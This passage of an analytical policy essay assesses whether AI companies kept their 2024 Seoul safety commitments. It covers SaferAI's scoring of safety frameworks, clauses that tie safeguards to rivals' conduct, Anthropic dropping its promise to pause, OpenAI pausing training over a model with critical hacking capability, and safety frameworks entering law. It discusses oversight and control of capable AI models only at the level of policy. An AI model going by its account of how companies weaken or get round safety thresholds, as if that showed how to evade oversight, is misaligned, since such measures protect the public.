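It is not plausible for Z.ai by 2026. GLM-5.3 scored 60 on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, level with the best open-weight model and three points behind Claude Opus 5. In Z.ai's own tests, it came first on CyberGym, a benchmark for finding software vulnerabilities, with 84.5% against 83.8% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports both results.

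A company without a frontier model can still write a framework. It can explain which capabilities would worry it and how it would notice them before any of its models come close to having them. METR has drafted an example for developers in this position, *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*. A company that thought the promise did not apply to it could also have published a short statement saying so by the deadline.

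If the companies that published nothing were exempt because their models were not advanced enough, fewer of the sixteen were "leading AI companies" than Sunak suggested.

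## Whether the frameworks bind the companies and set a precedent

Sunak said the commitments would ensure transparency and accountability. A published framework helps with accountability only if outsiders can use it to tell whether the company kept its word. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a SaferAI paper, scores the twelve published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall under four equally weighted dimensions: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance.

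Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. SaferAI also calculated that a company would score 54% if it adopted the best existing practice on every criterion, so most companies could improve a great deal by copying their rivals. That may be harder than it sounds, because on 16 of the 65 criteria the best score belongs to a company outside the five leading developers. Such a company can promise a lot if its own models are unlikely to trigger those commitments soon.

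SaferAI measured companies against the standards of the nuclear industry, which nobody in Seoul promised to meet, so a score of 18% does not mean that a company kept 18% of its Seoul promises. It also scored only what companies wrote, so a company with good practices but little documentation does badly. SaferAI had helped write G42's framework, which came third with 24%. The findings on particular clauses are more useful than the totals, because readers can check them against the documents.

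### Why vague wording matters

Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework set a threshold for models that could substantially accelerate AI research, and gave the example of doubling the 2020 to 2024 rate of progress. Version 3.0 compared progress only with "historical rates". If that rate doubled, an outsider could have used the old wording to argue that a model had reached the threshold. Under the new wording, Google could answer that the acceleration was not substantial, or measure it against a faster period.

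The changes at xAI were larger. Its February 2025 draft contained specific capability thresholds and a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. In the final version that August, xAI removed the thresholds and wrote that it "may" give outside testers access to unredacted material. Between the two versions, it released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on hacking tests, according to SaferAI. Even so, it is hard to say that xAI broke a promise, since the draft covered only models not yet in development and xAI removed the thresholds a month after releasing Grok 4.

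All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept in terms that an outsider could verify. This falls short even of the Seoul text, under which companies are supposed to say when a risk becomes intolerable. Many frameworks also leave it unclear who can stop a project. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, and in most cases the executives responsible for commercial results also make the final decision.

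SaferAI accepts that loose wording can be useful, because the field is young and a company still learning to manage these risks may do better with a document it can adapt. That would make the frameworks useful for the companies' own learning, but Sunak presented them as a way to hold companies to account.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Most frameworks leave pausing to the company's discretion, with wording such as "may consider." Several companies also let their rivals' conduct affect their own safeguards. Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely" enable someone to carry out a dangerous plan. If a competitor has already released a model that gives the same help, Meta's model does not reach the threshold, however dangerous it is. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework allows the company to justify a release on the grounds that it adds little risk beyond what competitors'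 models already pose. Version 2.0 had no such provision.

OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025, writing that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that critics had singled out this line. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the post announcing the change, OpenAI promised to acknowledge any such adjustment publicly.

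These clauses are reasonable in one respect, because if dangerous help is already freely available, a company that withholds its own model may lose business without making anyone safer. But safeguards can erode when several companies reason this way. One releases a poorly protected model, a second matches it because the added risk is small, and a third cites both to justify its own. Each step looks minor, but together they leave the public with three dangerous models instead of one, and no company with strong safeguards.

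The promise to halt was supposed to prevent this. The Seoul text requires companies to keep risks below their thresholds whatever their competitors do. A company that defines its thresholds relative to its competitors can still claim to satisfy that wording, but its promise no longer restrains it when a rival is reckless.

### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic's retreat attracted the most attention because the company had gone furthest in promising to pause. It had described its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework, as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 without that commitment.

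Anthropic's old promise was always somewhat weaker than it sounded. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI, points to an escape clause in a footnote. In 2023 the clause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. In the second version, from October 2024, five months after agreeing to the Seoul commitments, Anthropic widened it to cover any competitor about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

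| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks that Anthropic cannot reduce to an acceptable level | Pause development and release | No general promise to pause |
| Future safeguards | Strong by default, weaker if competitors lag behind | Modest by default, stronger if competitors match them or Anthropic has a clear lead |
| Protecting model weights from hostile states | Anthropic's own commitment at higher levels of capability | A recommendation to the whole industry |
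| Existing safeguards against chemical and biological misuse | In force from May 2025 | Kept |
| Reporting | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Also a report on overall risk every three to six months, and a public list of safety goals |

Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving models that could automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams. In one, Anthropic has a clear lead and no competitor will soon catch up. In the other, all competitors with such models can make a strong case that they have contained the risk. Neither situation includes a close race with a careless competitor, which is when a promise to halt would be hardest to keep and most valuable. Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July 2026, and the latest version still has an appendix on competitors.

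Its main argument is that one company cannot control the overall risk. If a careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic (2026) gave three more reasons in a post about the change. First, the tests were less decisive than it had hoped. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but longer laboratory trials did not clearly show that the risk was high. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, some of the strongest security measures might be impossible without government help.

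Williams and Freund first criticized the update and then warmed to it. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and preferred an honest statement of its limits to a promise it would not keep. They also valued the new risk reports, in which Anthropic must explain why it went ahead with a model. But they expected the change to make Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and feared that other companies would copy the weaker promise without the extra reporting. Others were harsher, and Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments.

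Anthropic's argument is also awkward for Sunak's claim. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI had all promised in Seoul to halt. If that promise had been credible, Anthropic would have had much less reason to fear that these rivals would carry on while it paused. Anthropic conceded that this situation had "not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It could also point to DeepSeek and Alibaba, which had promised nothing in Seoul. Whichever rivals it feared, Anthropic was not confident enough to stop alone, even with the joint text in place.

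By mid-2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of a coordinated slowdown or pause. The Future of Life Institute notes that they did so on the condition that well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stop at the same time on verifiable terms. The Seoul commitments provided for neither verification nor a simultaneous halt.

### OpenAI's pause

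The best evidence that a framework can restrain a company came from OpenAI in August 2026. The company's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines a "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which a model reaches if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet the standard for that threshold.

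On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that an unreleased model, Astra, had reached this level. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, on the latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Fortune (2026) called it the first time OpenAI had paused aspects of AI development over safety concerns.

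OpenAI reported that the pause was very expensive and delayed its research. It estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. OpenAI slowed down even though its competitors had not agreed to do the same, which is some evidence against the view that no company can stop alone.

Some training and testing of Astra continued under stricter security while other work remained paused. OpenAI also attributed the slowdown to a recent security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, so the framework may not have been decisive. Nobody outside the company decided when training could resume. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model met the Critical threshold, and it set out stronger safeguards for the model's release.

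OpenAI also announced that it would revise the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) linked the rewrite to models approaching or reaching the critical thresholds. Anthropic had also wanted to restructure its policy before its models reached the higher levels. A company has good reason to update a rule when the danger it describes becomes concrete, because the company knows more by then. But the rule also becomes burdensome at that point, and outsiders cannot easily tell which reason mattered more.

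### The finding that four companies retreated

In its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public material and a survey that five of the companies answered. Each expert decided how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+.

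Axios noted that several of the panel's members share the institute's worries about catastrophic AI risk. One of them, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said on the Future of Life Institute's website that companies now planned to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". His claim goes further than the documents do, since OpenAI's framework, for example, still rules out releasing a highly capable model before safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk.

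The finding of a retreat doesn't depend on the panel's opinions, because Anthropic acknowledged its own change and the clauses about competitors that OpenAI and Google DeepMind added are public. But "weakened or voided" covers different cases. Anthropic dropped a general promise to pause, while OpenAI kept a written duty to halt but allowed itself to adjust its requirements. The panel also considered evidence only up to 3 June, two months before OpenAI's pause.

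### A breach or a permitted change

The Seoul commitments let companies change their approaches if they explain the changes publicly. Whether these companies broke the commitments depends on whether that clause also covers the promise to halt in paragraph IV.

Those who see a breach can argue that an "approach" is a way of keeping a promise, so a company may change its tests or safeguards but not drop the promise itself. Otherwise the companies could later take back anything they promised. Anthropic's new policy also seems to contradict paragraph IV directly, since the company could conclude that the overall risk was unacceptably high and still proceed because stopping would not help unless others stopped too.

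The permissive reading fits the wording better because the clause makes no exception for paragraph IV. Changing a policy also wouldn't in itself breach that paragraph. A company would breach it only by going ahead with a model whose risks exceeded its thresholds, which the company sets itself.

Even the permissive reading requires companies to explain their changes publicly. Anthropic published its new policy with a record of changes and a long account of its reasons, while SaferAI found no clear justification for several of the changes by Google DeepMind and xAI. The Seoul text was meant to ensure accountability, yet on this reading Anthropic, which gave up the most prominent promise, has a better claim to have followed it than companies that made smaller changes with less explanation.

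### From company policy to law

Sunak's remaining claim, that the agreement set a precedent for global standards, has held up better. Safety frameworks have become part of the law in several places.

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. Providers can demonstrate compliance by signing the code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that also covers models they use only internally. The law allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework, although SaferAI notes that what counts as a violation is still unclear. New York's RAISE Act also requires developers to publish frameworks.

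In response, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework in December 2025. The following May, OpenAI (2026) introduced one that explains how its practices align with the Californian act and the EU code. In that document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI credits METR's original proposal for responsible scaling policies as an influence.

It is unclear how much of the precedent is due to the Seoul commitments. Williams and Freund describe company frameworks as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU, and Anthropic believes the principles behind its own policy helped inform those laws. Both accounts start with Anthropic's 2023 policy, and neither credits Seoul. Lawmakers could have borrowed the idea directly from Anthropic or METR.

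The Seoul summit probably made safety frameworks seem normal. Before it, a law requiring them would have imposed the practice of three laboratories on every other developer. At Seoul, many of the leading developers voluntarily promised to write one, which makes it difficult for them to argue that a legal requirement to do so would be unworkable.

The result is still too limited to call "global". The three laws apply in Europe and two American states. China has its own binding laws and technical standards for AI. Z.ai, a Chinese company that signed the Seoul commitments, told the Future of Life Institute in effect that it would follow government guidance on the most extreme risks. The institute's reviewers called this "complete passivity".

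### Whether the pledges prepared the law or delayed it

Supporters of voluntary pledges can argue that the pledges gave lawmakers evidence they would have lacked in 2023. Companies had tried out thresholds, reports and internal procedures before any legislature required them, and had shown that some were practical. Anthropic, for instance, found that it could implement its stricter safeguards against chemical and biological misuse at a reasonable cost.

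The opposing view is that pledges let governments put off legislation by pointing to companies' promises. The clearest support comes from Britain, where Michelle Donelan defended her government's caution in 2024 partly because, she said, voluntary agreements were working. In the United States, Anthropic complained in 2026 that safety had yet to gain meaningful traction at the federal level. But the company blamed a political shift towards competitiveness and growth, and Congress probably would not have acted sooner if the companies had promised nothing in Seoul.

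California's law took effect less than two years after the summit, which is quick for legislation on a new technology. The evidence suggests that voluntary frameworks prepared the way for the law there and in the EU. California's law also inherited a weakness from those frameworks, because each company still chooses what to promise. The state fines a company for violating its own framework, which gives the company a reason to write one that is hard to violate. If the company leaves out the promise to halt, the state can't enforce it.
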